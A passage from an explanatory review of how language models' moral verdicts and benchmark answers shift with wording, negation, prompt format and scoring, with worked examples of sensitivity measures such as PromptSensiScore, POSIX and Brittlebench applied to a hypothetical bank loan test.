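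Across all 11 alterations, 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The other 42% only changed whether someone else shared the blame or the innocence. The narrator's status changed in 28% of GPT-4.1's flips but 78% of Qwen's.

Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. The rate was 29.8% for verdicts against the narrator, 50.6% when everyone was at fault and 54.0% when no one was. These rates are inconsistent with the overall flip rate of 12.4%. Since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, the overall rate would be about 18% even if all the remaining verdicts had flipped at 29.8%, the lowest of the other three rates. The order of the categories is more believable than the exact figures.

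#### Sentences that shift blame

Each of these six sentences tells the model something new, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

| Example of the added sentence | Intended effect | Verdicts flipped | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | More blame for the narrator | 11.6% | As intended, and the largest shift, at 4.3 points |
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | More blame | 12.1% | As intended |
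| "I feel like I messed up here" | More blame | 10.5% | As intended |
| "They've done this kind of thing before" | Less blame | 10.6% | As intended, and the most effective of the three defences |
| "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | Less blame | 9.1% | Mixed and weaker |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | Less blame | 11.0% | The opposite: blame rose by 1.9 points |

In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally said no one was at fault. When his closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. Models that simply flattered the narrator would have shown the opposite pattern.

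The three defences did little to help narrators overall. They moved 938 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 1,404 the other way. Surface edits and retellings together produced almost the same ratio, 1,254 to 1,852, though they weren't meant to favour anyone. This may be partly because most original verdicts cleared the narrator, so more verdicts could change towards blame.

#### Changing how the model has to answer

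The researchers also varied the protocol, meaning the way a prompt asks for an answer. In the standard version, one message contained the instructions and the post, and the model gave its verdict before explaining it. A second version asked for the explanation first. A third moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. A fourth contained only the post, without instructions or a list of verdicts.

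On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts across the four models, and moving the instructions to the system prompt flipped 22.5%. The effect of the system prompt ranged from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1, though with 100 posts these figures have a margin of error of up to about 10 points either way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the relocated instructions as identical, but the published system prompt defines the verdicts more briefly, so some of its effect could come from the rewording.

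The study reports 67.6% agreement between the three structured protocols across the full sample of 1,200 original and altered posts. Its breakdown by model gives somewhat higher averages, from 71% for DeepSeek to 78% for Claude. By either measure, two protocols gave different verdicts on roughly a quarter to a third of the posts.

Giving the models the post without instructions changed the answers most, and 55% of verdicts differed from those in the standard version. The models blamed only the narrator in 9.2% of cases, down from 38.2%, and gave no verdict in 21%. They mostly offered support and practical advice, so another model had to classify their responses as one of the five verdicts. It agreed with two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 68% of the time. Some of the 55% must therefore be classification error, although agreement was much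 higher on the simpler question of whether the advice blamed the narrator.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's samples don't allow a fair comparison between protocol and retelling, although the researchers conclude that protocol matters more than anything in the story. The 1,200 posts used to test protocol were split equally among four verdicts, whereas more than half of the full set blamed only the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The protocol tests therefore had a much larger share of cases that were easy to flip. Protocol clearly matters, but ranking it against retelling would require testing both on the same posts.

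#### What the reasoning showed

Extended reasoning hardly reduced dependence on the protocol in the two models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva could compare with and without it. All three structured protocols produced the same verdict in 69.2% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and 67.8% without it. The figures for DeepSeek were 61.3% for its reasoning model, R1, and 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but they are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

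The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine 9,819 reasoning traces from Claude, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In 58.3% of them, the model leaned towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before properly considering both sides. Most traces contained some attempt to check the conclusion, but the check was serious in only 28.4%. That share was 50.0% for Claude and 14.0% for QwQ-32B, which kept writing "but wait" and switching between alternatives without settling on consistent conclusions.

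Of the posts that prompted a model to check its reasoning under all three protocols, 37.9% got the same verdict every time, compared with 76.2% of posts that prompted no checks. Difficult posts probably cause both the checks and the disagreement, so this gap doesn't show that checking makes a model less consistent. When one model checked its reasoning on a post, the others usually did too.

### "Should" and "should not"

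A retelling may change the meaning slightly, which makes flips hard to interpret. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, avoided most of this difficulty by adding or removing "not". They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven areas such as medicine, finance and the military. Each dilemma came with a proposal in four versions. For the late fee, these would be:

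| Version | Proposal |
|---|---|
| F0 | She should waive the fee. |
| F1 | She should not waive the fee. |
| F2 | She should help the customer even if it means she must waive the fee. |
| F3 | She should not help the customer if it means she must waive the fee. |

The model had to agree or disagree and then give its reasoning. It answered every version 30 times at temperature 0.7, for 26,880 planned responses. F0 and F1 differ only in the word "not". F2 and F3 also mention a goal and add a condition, so a change in the model's answers between F0 and F3 has several possible causes.

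#### The Negation Sensitivity Index

To compare the versions, Elkins and Chun convert each answer into a position on the action. Agreeing with a "should" counts as 1 and disagreeing as 0. For a "should not", the values are reversed. The Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is the spread of the resulting averages:

NSI = highest share counted as endorsing the action − lowest share

In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, but he could easily rob a store. The pooled results for the eight commercial models from US companies were as follows.

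| Proposal | Agreed | Counted as endorsing robbery |
|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 40% | 40% |
| He should not rob the store | 2% | 98% |
| He should save his daughter even if he must rob the store | 44% | 44% |
| He should not save his daughter if he must rob the store | 100% | 0% |

For the first two proposals, the index is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. For all four, it is 0.98 − 0 = 0.98. The second and fourth rows are very hard to reconcile, because the models almost never agreed that the man should not rob the store, yet always agreed that he should not save his daughter if that required robbing it. This could be a coding error, so the raw answers are worth checking before relying on this example.

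#### Why rejecting "should not" is weaker than endorsing "should"

The index treats disagreement with "She should not waive the fee" as support for waiving it. But someone can reject a prohibition without thinking that the action is a duty:

| View of waiving the fee | "She should" | "She should not" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Agree | Disagree | 0 |
| Forbidden | Disagree | Agree | 0 |
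| Allowed but not required | Disagree | Disagree | 1 |

The third view is coherent, and probably the most common one about late fees, yet it gets the worst possible score. Because of this problem, Elkins and Chun treated the index as an upper bound and had people read a sample of the answers.

Two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the reasoning, and sorted them into five groups: those that supported the action, opposed it, treated it as allowed but not required, were uncertain, or refused to answer. The agree/disagree measure had counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, but the annotators found that 39 of them (38%) did not support the action. The model's reasoning opposed the action in 25 of the 39. Another eight were uncertain, five were refusals, and one treated the action as allowed but not required.

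Apparent endorsements were more often false for the negated proposals. For F3, 26 of the 57 were false, compared with none of the nine for F0. Elkins and Chun deliberately included extra responses to negated proposals, so 38% is the rate in their sample, not in all 26,880 responses.

They infer from the single "allowed but not required" response that this view can't explain the instability. That seems right for their sample, though a forced choice followed by one short paragraph does little to elicit the answer that an action is optional. More often, the verdict and the reasoning contradicted each other, which happened in 13% of all coded responses. The required format put the verdict first, so a model without a separate reasoning step had to give its verdict before writing any reasons.

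Real endorsement was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", according to the annotators' coding after adjustment for the make-up of the sample. The gap is much smaller than the agree/disagree measure suggests for many models, but it is based on few responses.

#### Small and commercial models

The small models were Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini. The table shows the share of answers that the agree/disagree measure counted as endorsing the action.

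| Proposal | 4 small open models | 8 US commercial models | 4 Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0: should | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| F1: should not | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| F2: goal, even if | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| F3: not the goal, if | 100% | 57% | 44% |

Small models mostly answered "disagree" whether the statement said "should" or "should not". They agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, and with F3 they disagreed every time. A program that could only answer "disagree" would score 0%, 100%, 0% and 100%, which is fairly close to their column in the table. Their scores therefore don't show that they approve of most actions when the statement forbids them.

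Elkins and Chun suggest that small models react to words like "rob" and overlook "not". That would explain the similar answers to F0 and F1. It fits less well with the drop in agreement from 31% for F2 to zero for F3, since a model that overlooked "not" should have answered those two much more alike. A tendency to answer "disagree", perhaps stronger for complicated sentences, explains more of the pattern and resembles the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in much larger models.

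The commercial models varied widely. Over all four versions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest index, at 0.18, followed by Grok 4.1 with reasoning and DeepSeek V3.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, worse than one of the small models. The margins of error are wide, so the order of closely ranked models is uncertain. Noise also inflates the index, because the highest and lowest of several noisy averages differ even when wording has no effect. Subtracting the difference expected by chance lowers Gemini's index to 0.07.

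Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. Reasoning helped more here than van Nuenen and Sachdeva found, possibly because keeping track of "not" is a logical task that reasoning can help with, while deciding who is to blame for a quarrel is not. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and their margins of error overlap. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the index in the seven models tested, so random sampling did not cause the instability.

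The index was 0.65 for the financial dilemmas and 0.36 for the medical ones. Elkins and Chun call this difference exploratory because each area had only two dilemmas. The financial ones were about robbing a store and withholding taxes in protest, so they can't be used to predict decisions about loans.

### Does instability show that a model has no moral view?

Elkins and Chun argue that a model whose stance reverses with the phrasing is assessing the sentence rather than the situation. Their reasoning is roughly that a model with a view about a case would give the same verdict however the case was presented, so a model whose verdict changes has no view about that case.

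The first premise is too strong, because a view is only one of the things that affect an answer. Suppose that

log-odds of blaming the narrator = v + b

where v comes from the facts of the case and b from the presentation. The verdict flips only if b points the other way and is larger than v, which happens most easily when v is close to zero, as with a borderline loan applicant. A flip therefore shows that v was small compared with b, which is consistent with a weak view as well as with none.

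The results also differ too much between cases for a general conclusion. Most models in MoralChoice chose to stop for the pedestrian, and verdicts against the other party in a quarrel rarely flipped. Something about those cases determined the answer under nearly every presentation. If that counts as a view, models have views about some cases and not others. Flip rates can't show whether a program can hold a view in any richer sense.

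But this defence is limited, because finding v would require removing b, and there is no neutral way to present a case. Researchers can average over many presentations, as Scherrer and colleagues did, but the result depends on which ones they include and how they weight them. The weights hardly matter when nearly all reasonable presentations lead to the same verdict. Otherwise, any conclusion about the model's underlying view partly reflects the prompts.

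#### People also shift

People's moral answers also depend on presentation, as in the disease problem. *A moral Turing test* describes another well-known case, in which people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they have to push the victim themselves. Few would conclude from this that people have no moral views, so inconsistency alone can't prove that models have none.

That answers the philosophical argument but doesn't make the models reliable. Cheung and colleagues tested people and models on the same dilemmas, and the models had a stronger omission bias than people and also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. The other two studies had no human comparison group, so it is unknown whether people would reverse fewer verdicts after a retelling.

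It may also be a mistake to remove every human bias from a model. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that some biases are useful shortcuts, so developers have to decide which ones to keep. Caution about causing harm directly could be worth keeping, but a preference for the word "no" is harder to justify.

#### Narration can carry evidence

A sensible judge takes account of who is telling the story and what they admit, so a harsher verdict may be correct when the narrator adds, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way." Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept this for the added sentences, and concede that even a careful retelling can subtly change how much a person seems to have intended.

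A change in verdict may be justified when a retelling adds something to the story. That defence doesn't apply when the verdict depends on whether the model gives its explanation first, because the order adds nothing to the story. It also doesn't apply when the verdict depends on whether the question uses "should" or "should not", unless the model treats the action as optional, which almost none of the coded responses did. These two kinds of change are better evidence of a fault than the 24.3% figure for retellings, which gets more attention.

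#### Flips gather in ambiguous cases

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts which varied more between identical runs were also more likely to flip after an edit. They measured the two on separate runs, so the link isn't circular. This supports the idea that the models are uncertain about hard cases, as a thoughtful person would be.

A model can be close to the other verdict without giving any sign of it, whereas a thoughtful person who is unsure will usually say so. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three identical runs for 96.1% of posts, so a user who repeated the question would think its verdicts were stable. Yet retelling flipped 17.2% of them and moving the instructions flipped 39%. Variation across identical runs was also more weakly correlated with flips for GPT-4.1 (r = 0.23) than for DeepSeek V3 (r = 0.49).

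The studies may hide some of this uncertainty. Elkins and Chun allowed only "agree" or "disagree", so a model's verdict could not indicate that either answer about the fee was reasonable. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a post with no instructions, about a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. Some of the moral views that seem to reverse in these experiments may exist only because the prompt required a verdict.

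## Measuring sensitivity to wording and format

A published flip rate applies to the models, cases and rewordings that were tested, and the loan officer's may all be different. She can still use the published methods to measure how much her results depend on the prompt.

### Planning and running a test

Suppose the bank has 200 past applications, and its most experienced lenders have agreed on the right decision for each. The officer could test a model in seven steps:

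1. List the changes to the prompt that could happen in real use.
2. Write variants that contain those changes.
3. Have people check that each variant keeps the meaning.
4. Repeat identical prompts to find the noise floor.
5. Run every application under every variant.
6. Score the replies.
7. Report the whole distribution of results, not just the average or the best score.

The result depends heavily on which changes are tested. If a bank's software fills in a fixed template, typing errors can get in only through free-text fields such as the purpose of the loan. But an employee may reword the instructions, and a software update may change the format of the record from a list to JSON. A test full of typing errors would overstate the risk to this bank, and one that varied only the punctuation would probably understate it.

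A language model can draft the variants, but people should check them. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had two open models reword 11,469 general-knowledge questions, and kept nine variants of each after filtering out invalid ones. One variant of "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" asked about a "geographical location" instead. Llama 3.1 gave a reply about a confluence in Sudan, which the researchers counted as wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum. The reply is vague, but the new question no longer asked for a city. Reviewers should check the variants before anyone runs them, because afterwards they may be tempted to reject a variant for giving an awkward result.

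Predicting which variants will fail would take less compute than running them all, but nobody seems able to do this well yet. Razavi and colleagues tried several methods, including asking the model whether it could answer. On one of their two question sets, the best classifier was right about 66% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right slightly more than half the time.

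Repeating prompts shows how much two variants would disagree by chance. Suppose the model approves one applicant with probability p under one variant and q under another. The two noise floors are then 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). The probability that a run of the first disagrees with a run of the second is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the average of the two noise floors. Subtracting it leaves (p − q)², the part due to the wording. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the variants disagree 34% of the time, the average noise floor is 30%, and the wording accounts for the other 4 percentage points. In this example the applicant's chance of approval differs by 20 percentage points between the two wordings, so even a small excess over the noise floor can matter. The calculation requires at least two runs of every variant, because some wordings may give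 noisier answers than others.

Testing 200 applications on 12 variants, twice each, takes 4,800 runs. Giving each variant its own batch of applications would take fewer runs, but a variant whose batch had many borderline applicants would look worse than the others.

When scoring, the officer should record each decision and whether it was right, and count unreadable replies and refusals separately. An LLM judge that must label every reply APPROVE or DECLINE would turn an abstention into a decision. The same risk arises when a judge sorts free-form moral advice into verdicts.

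### What the common measures calculate

The small invented test below has four cases and four variants, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Case | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56.25% |

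The spread is 75 − 50 = 25 points. FormatSpread and the Format Sensitivity Index both report this quantity for accuracy, and the Negation Sensitivity Index does the same for endorsement rates. It depends only on the best and worst variants, while the standard deviation uses all of them. If a₁ to a_K are the accuracies of K variants and ā is their average, then

standard deviation = √[Σ(a_k − ā)² / K]

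which is 10.8 points here. Neither measure detects changes that cancel out. Variants 2 and 3 both score 50%, yet they disagree about cases C and D, which make up half the test.

The flip rate does detect such changes. It is 50% between variants 2 and 3, zero between variants 2 and 4, and 29% on average over the six pairs. Some studies instead count the cases that change under any variant, which here is two out of four, or 50%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of variants it covers.

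#### PromptSensiScore

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, developed PromptSensiScore (PSS) to measure changes within individual cases. Let Y_i be the score for one case under variant i. They average the difference between scores over all pairs of variants:

S = Σ_{i<j} |Y_i − Y_j| / [K(K − 1)/2]

PSS is the average of S over all cases. In case C, correctness differs in three of the six pairs, so S is 0.5. In case D, it differs in four, so S is 0.67. The other two cases score zero, which gives a PSS of 0.29. When answers are either right or wrong, PSS equals the average flip rate in correctness. It also works for graded replies, where scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would differ by 0.3.

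As a rule of thumb, Zhuo and colleagues consider a model highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1, though they add that some tasks require greater robustness. This threshold is too easy to meet when accuracy is high. With the 12 variants used in their main tests, a model that gets 96% of answers right can't have a PSS above about 0.08, however its mistakes are distributed. A low score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy. The score also depends heavily on the task. Among the eight open models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, Qwen1.5 14B was robust on commonsense questions but the most sensitive on competition maths.

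#### The share of variance due to the prompt

Another approach separates the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the cases. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a standard result about variance. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the case and P is the prompt variant, then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term on the right is the variance between the cases' average scores, which is high when some cases are consistently easier than others. The second is the average variance within a case, which is zero if no case changes between right and wrong. They define brittleness as the second term's share of the total variance.

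In the example, nine of the 16 answers are correct, so the total variance is 9/16 × 7/16 = 63/256. The variance within case C is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and within case D it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Cases A and B have none, so the average variance within the four cases is 7/64. The share due to the prompt is therefore (7/64) / (63/256) = 4/9, or about 44%.

The prompt can account for a large share of the variance even when few answers change. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 cases right and gets the other two right under half the variants. The prompt then accounts for 51% of the variance, although the results for 98% of the cases never change. The officer should report the flip rate next to the share of variance.

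#### Sensitivity and consistency

The officer may also want to test new applications before anyone has decided what the right answers are. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a measure for this situation, which they call sensitivity. They combine a model's answers to one case under all the variants into a single set of probabilities. If p(y) is the average probability of answer y and there are C possible answers, then

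sensitivity = −Σ_y p(y) ln p(y) / ln C

This is the entropy that Scherrer and colleagues used for moral choices, extended to more than two answers. Its maximum is still 1. With two possible decisions, case C scores 0.81 and case D scores 1, and the average over the four cases is 0.45. Case B scores 0 because the model always gives the same wrong answer.

Their second measure, consistency, compares two cases x and x′ that belong in the same class. It requires the correct labels:

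consistency = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

Suppose the bank should approve applicants A and C. The model approves A under every variant and C under three of the four, so their consistency is 0.75. When sensitivity and consistency are both high, rewording causes similar mistakes across the class, and Errica and colleagues suggest working on the prompt. When sensitivity is high but consistency is low, the mistakes differ from case to case, so the problem may be the model.

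They recommend choosing models with low sensitivity and high consistency, but a program that gives every input the same answer would be perfect on both measures. Accuracy is therefore still necessary. In their own results, Llama 3 70B had a sensitivity of 0.04 when sorting scientific papers into seven fields with 30 rewordings of the prompt, but its accuracy score was only 0.63.

Sensitivity was more useful for finding unclear instructions. In a task that sorted questions by the type of answer they require, the ten questions with the highest sensitivity for Llama 3 70B were all about dates, such as when the telephone was invented. The dataset classed dates as "Number", but the prompt didn't mention this. After Errica and colleagues added a sentence explaining it, correct answers to those ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Similarly, if a loan model's decisions vary most for applicants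 whose savings figure is missing, the bank's prompt may lack instructions for treating missing values.

#### POSIX

A model's probabilities can change a great deal without changing its answer. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure these changes directly. For N prompts with the same meaning, let y_j be the model's reply to prompt x_j, and let L_j be the length of that reply in tokens. The index for one case is

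ψ = 1/[N(N − 1)] × Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) × |ln[P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j)]|

and POSIX is the average of ψ over all cases. Each term compares the probability of a reply under the prompt that produced it with its probability under another prompt.

Suppose a model approves an applicant with a probability of 90% under one prompt variant and 60% under another. At temperature zero it approves the applicant under both, so the flip rate is zero, but ψ is ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41, treating each decision as one token. If the probability of approval instead falls from 52% to 49.5%, the decision flips, but ψ is only 0.05. The flip rate better predicts what will happen to applicants, while the officer can use POSIX to detect that the wording has a strong effect even though no decision has changed yet.

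Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, changing the template had the largest effect for every model, with POSIX values between 0.81 and 1.67. Llama 3 8B scored 1.11, which means the probability of a reply typically changed by a factor of about three per token. The same model scored only 0.09 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests with longer answers, paraphrasing the prompt had the largest effect for six of the eight models.

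These values can be high for harmless reasons. If one template asks for a letter and another for a number, the reply "B" becomes very unlikely under the second, even if the model still chooses the same option. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two replies with the same meaning can have very different probabilities. The officer would also need the probability of a given reply under a different prompt, which some commercial services don't provide.

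| Measure | Result for the four cases | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 25 points | Correct answers | Changes that cancel out, and every variant between the best and worst |
| Standard deviation | 10.8 points | Correct answers | Changes that cancel out |
| Flip rate | 29% for an average pair | The model's answers only | Whether either answer is right |
| PromptSensiScore | 0.29 | Correct answers or graded scores | Changes from one wrong answer to another |
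| Share of variance due to the prompt | 44% | Correct answers | Changes from one wrong answer to another, and how many cases changed |
| Sensitivity | 0.45 | The model's answers only, from a fixed list | Whether the answers are right |
| Consistency | 0.75 for cases A and C | The correct class of each case | Whether the shared answer is right |
| POSIX | Needs probabilities | The probability of each reply under every variant | Whether the reply is right, and whether two replies mean the same |

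The measures based on a model's answers also need repeated runs, even at temperature zero, since random variation makes them look worse.

### Estimating many variants from a few runs

A full test becomes expensive with 100 variants. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to estimate the results from a small part of the grid. They adapted a model from educational testing, in which a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. In PromptEval, prompts take the place of pupils:

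P(prompt i is correct on case j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

Here θ_i is how well the prompt works, and β_j is how difficult the case is. A prompt with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a case with β = 0 and a 27% chance on a harder case with β = 2.

The program chooses which combinations to run by repeatedly pairing a prompt that has had the fewest runs so far with a case that has also had few. It then estimates the θ and β values from the results by logistic regression and uses them to predict the missing answers. It averages the real and predicted answers for each prompt to estimate that prompt's accuracy, then sorts these accuracies to find the median or, say, the level that 5% of prompts fall below. The estimates improve if the program also has a description of each prompt, such as whether it contains colons or line breaks, because similar prompts tend to perform similarly.

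On MMLU, PromptEval could estimate the distribution of performance across 100 prompt templates with about as many evaluations as testing two templates in full. The estimate of the median was usually accurate after 200 runs, but estimates for the best and worst templates required more. The extra runs matter for a bank, which has most reason to worry about poor performance.

The formula assumes that a better prompt improves the odds of success on every case by the same factor. If variants 2 and 3 in the worked example had the same θ, PromptEval would predict the same results for both, even though the two differ on half the cases. So PromptEval can estimate how accuracy varies between prompts, but not which answers change.

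The officer can estimate the average flip rate with almost as few runs. If she runs each application under two variants chosen at random, the share of applications that the model gets right under one variant and wrong under the other is an unbiased estimate of PSS. For 200 applications, this takes 400 runs, and a result of 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. She would still need to subtract the noise floor.

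Polo and colleagues also tested 15 open models on MMLU under 100 templates. Averaged over all 57 subjects, accuracy varied little, and Llama 3 70B was the best model under every template. Within a single subject, the spread was typically around 10 points for most models. Accuracy on the subject that matters to a user can therefore depend on the template even when the average over many subjects is stable.

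They found a similar problem in scoring. When they gave GPT-4o mini 100 different sets of instructions for judging other models' answers, the ranking of four models of similar ability changed under 36% of the sets. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should therefore test the judge's prompt as well.

### Separating prompt effects from scoring errors

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* is one of the broadest recent tests. Romanou and colleagues altered six sets of multiple-choice questions in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

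- word-level changes: typing errors, missing function words, extra spaces, and words split or run together
- padding: spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt
- additions: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording

The table shows how many points average accuracy fell under the most harmful change in each group. The prompts had no worked examples, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

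| Model | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

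Paraphrasing, the most likely change in an office, did very little harm except to GPT-5. Word-level changes hurt every model, but they were severe. By default, each word had a 50% chance of a typing error. The worst result was also taken from six word-level changes, compared with three changes in each of the other groups. Loan officers are unlikely to send prompts with mistakes in half the words or five quotation marks at each end.

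The effects of separate changes could also add up. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by as much as 45%, and the result depended on their order. A bank that expects both untidy text and a new layout therefore has reason to test them together.

They report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order, including two nearly equal models swapping places. Rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, is a better measure of how much the order changed. It falls to 0.94 if two neighbours among six models swap places. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so the order hardly changed, but line breaks at both ends gave 0.63, which indicates considerable reordering.

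#### Did the changes preserve meaning?

Romanou and colleagues treat a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest kinds of change and found five failures, or 0.2%. In one kind of failure, splitting a phrase such as "greater than" altered the logic of the question.

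The true failure rate may be higher. Three people checked a smaller sample, and their judgements matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 hardly ever reported a failure, most of the remaining 6% were probably questions that the people considered damaged but GPT-5 did not. Damaged questions could therefore explain part of the word-level drop, though probably not most of it.

The programming test shows how hard it can be to draw this line. Word-level changes cut the share of tasks that Qwen3 32B solved from 37% to 1%, mainly because the model copied the damaged words into its code. For example, it put a space in the middle of a variable called "number". A human reader would still understand the word, but the program could not run because the space meant it was no longer the same name.

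#### Why the estimate is an upper bound

According to Romanou and colleagues, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these figures include random variation. With repeated runs, the variance would have three parts:

total variance = variance between cases + variance between prompts + variance between identical runs

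Suppose a model answers every question correctly 80% of the time, whatever the wording. With one run per variant, it will still get each question right under some variants and wrong under others. The variance within each question will average about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the method will attribute all of it to the prompt, even though the prompt has no effect. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound on the effect of the changes they tested. Other changes could have a larger effect, and the reported figures don't count switches from one wrong answer to another.

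Replies that the scoring software cannot read can also inflate estimates of sensitivity. In one study, the software accepted an answer only if the model put it between a particular pair of tags. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so many of the model's replies probably contained no answer that the software could find.

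#### The case that scoring is to blame

Hua and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity in published tests to scoring errors. Scoring with an LLM judge cut the standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge from 0.28 to 0.005. It also fell for older models, from 0.14 to 0.02 for Llama-2-7B, so the improvement doesn't depend on recent models being more robust.

Rankings also became more stable, by varying amounts, on all five benchmarks where Hua and colleagues tried both ways of scoring. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the harder GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the template still considerably affected how the models ranked.

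An LLM judge can also introduce variation. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates for Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers was 0.020 when the model judged them itself and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini did. The choice of judge therefore had a larger effect than the templates did when GPT-4o mini was the judge.

Human marking offers a way to compare the two studies. For the questions that people marked, Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement between templates to the disagreement expected by chance. For right-or-wrong answers under K templates, it converts directly into the share of variance used in *Brittlebench*:

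share due to the prompt = (1 − κ) × (K − 1) / K

The published values of κ range from 0.67 to 0.79, so the prompt accounted for 19% to 30% of the variance on each benchmark. That is less than the roughly half that Romanou and colleagues found in most open models, but well above zero. The comparison is approximate, because the two studies used different models and Hua and colleagues tested milder changes on few questions. Hua and colleagues also used one answer per prompt, so their figures may include some random variation. Even so, scoring errors seem to explain only part of the sensitivity in published tests.

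Average accuracy hides much of the remaining sensitivity to templates. Only 73% of the human-marked questions kept the same result under all 12 templates. The difference between average and per-question results is clearest for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge. Its average accuracy hardly changed between templates once a judge did the scoring, but human markers found that 7 of the 50 questions they checked were right under some templates and wrong under others.

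## Reducing sensitivity to wording and format

The ways a user can reduce prompt sensitivity depend on her access to the model. Anyone who can prompt the model can send several versions of a prompt and compare the answers. Some corrections use the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, which some commercial services don't provide. Others change the model's weights or interfere with its computation, so they work only on models the user can run herself.

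The methods also act on different parts of the problem. Splitting the effect of presentation in the earlier formula for moral verdicts into two parts gives

log-odds of APPROVE = v + b + c

where v still comes from the facts, b is the push that one variant of the prompt gives to all applicants, and c is the extra push it gives to one applicant in particular. A correction that treats every applicant alike can remove b but not c.

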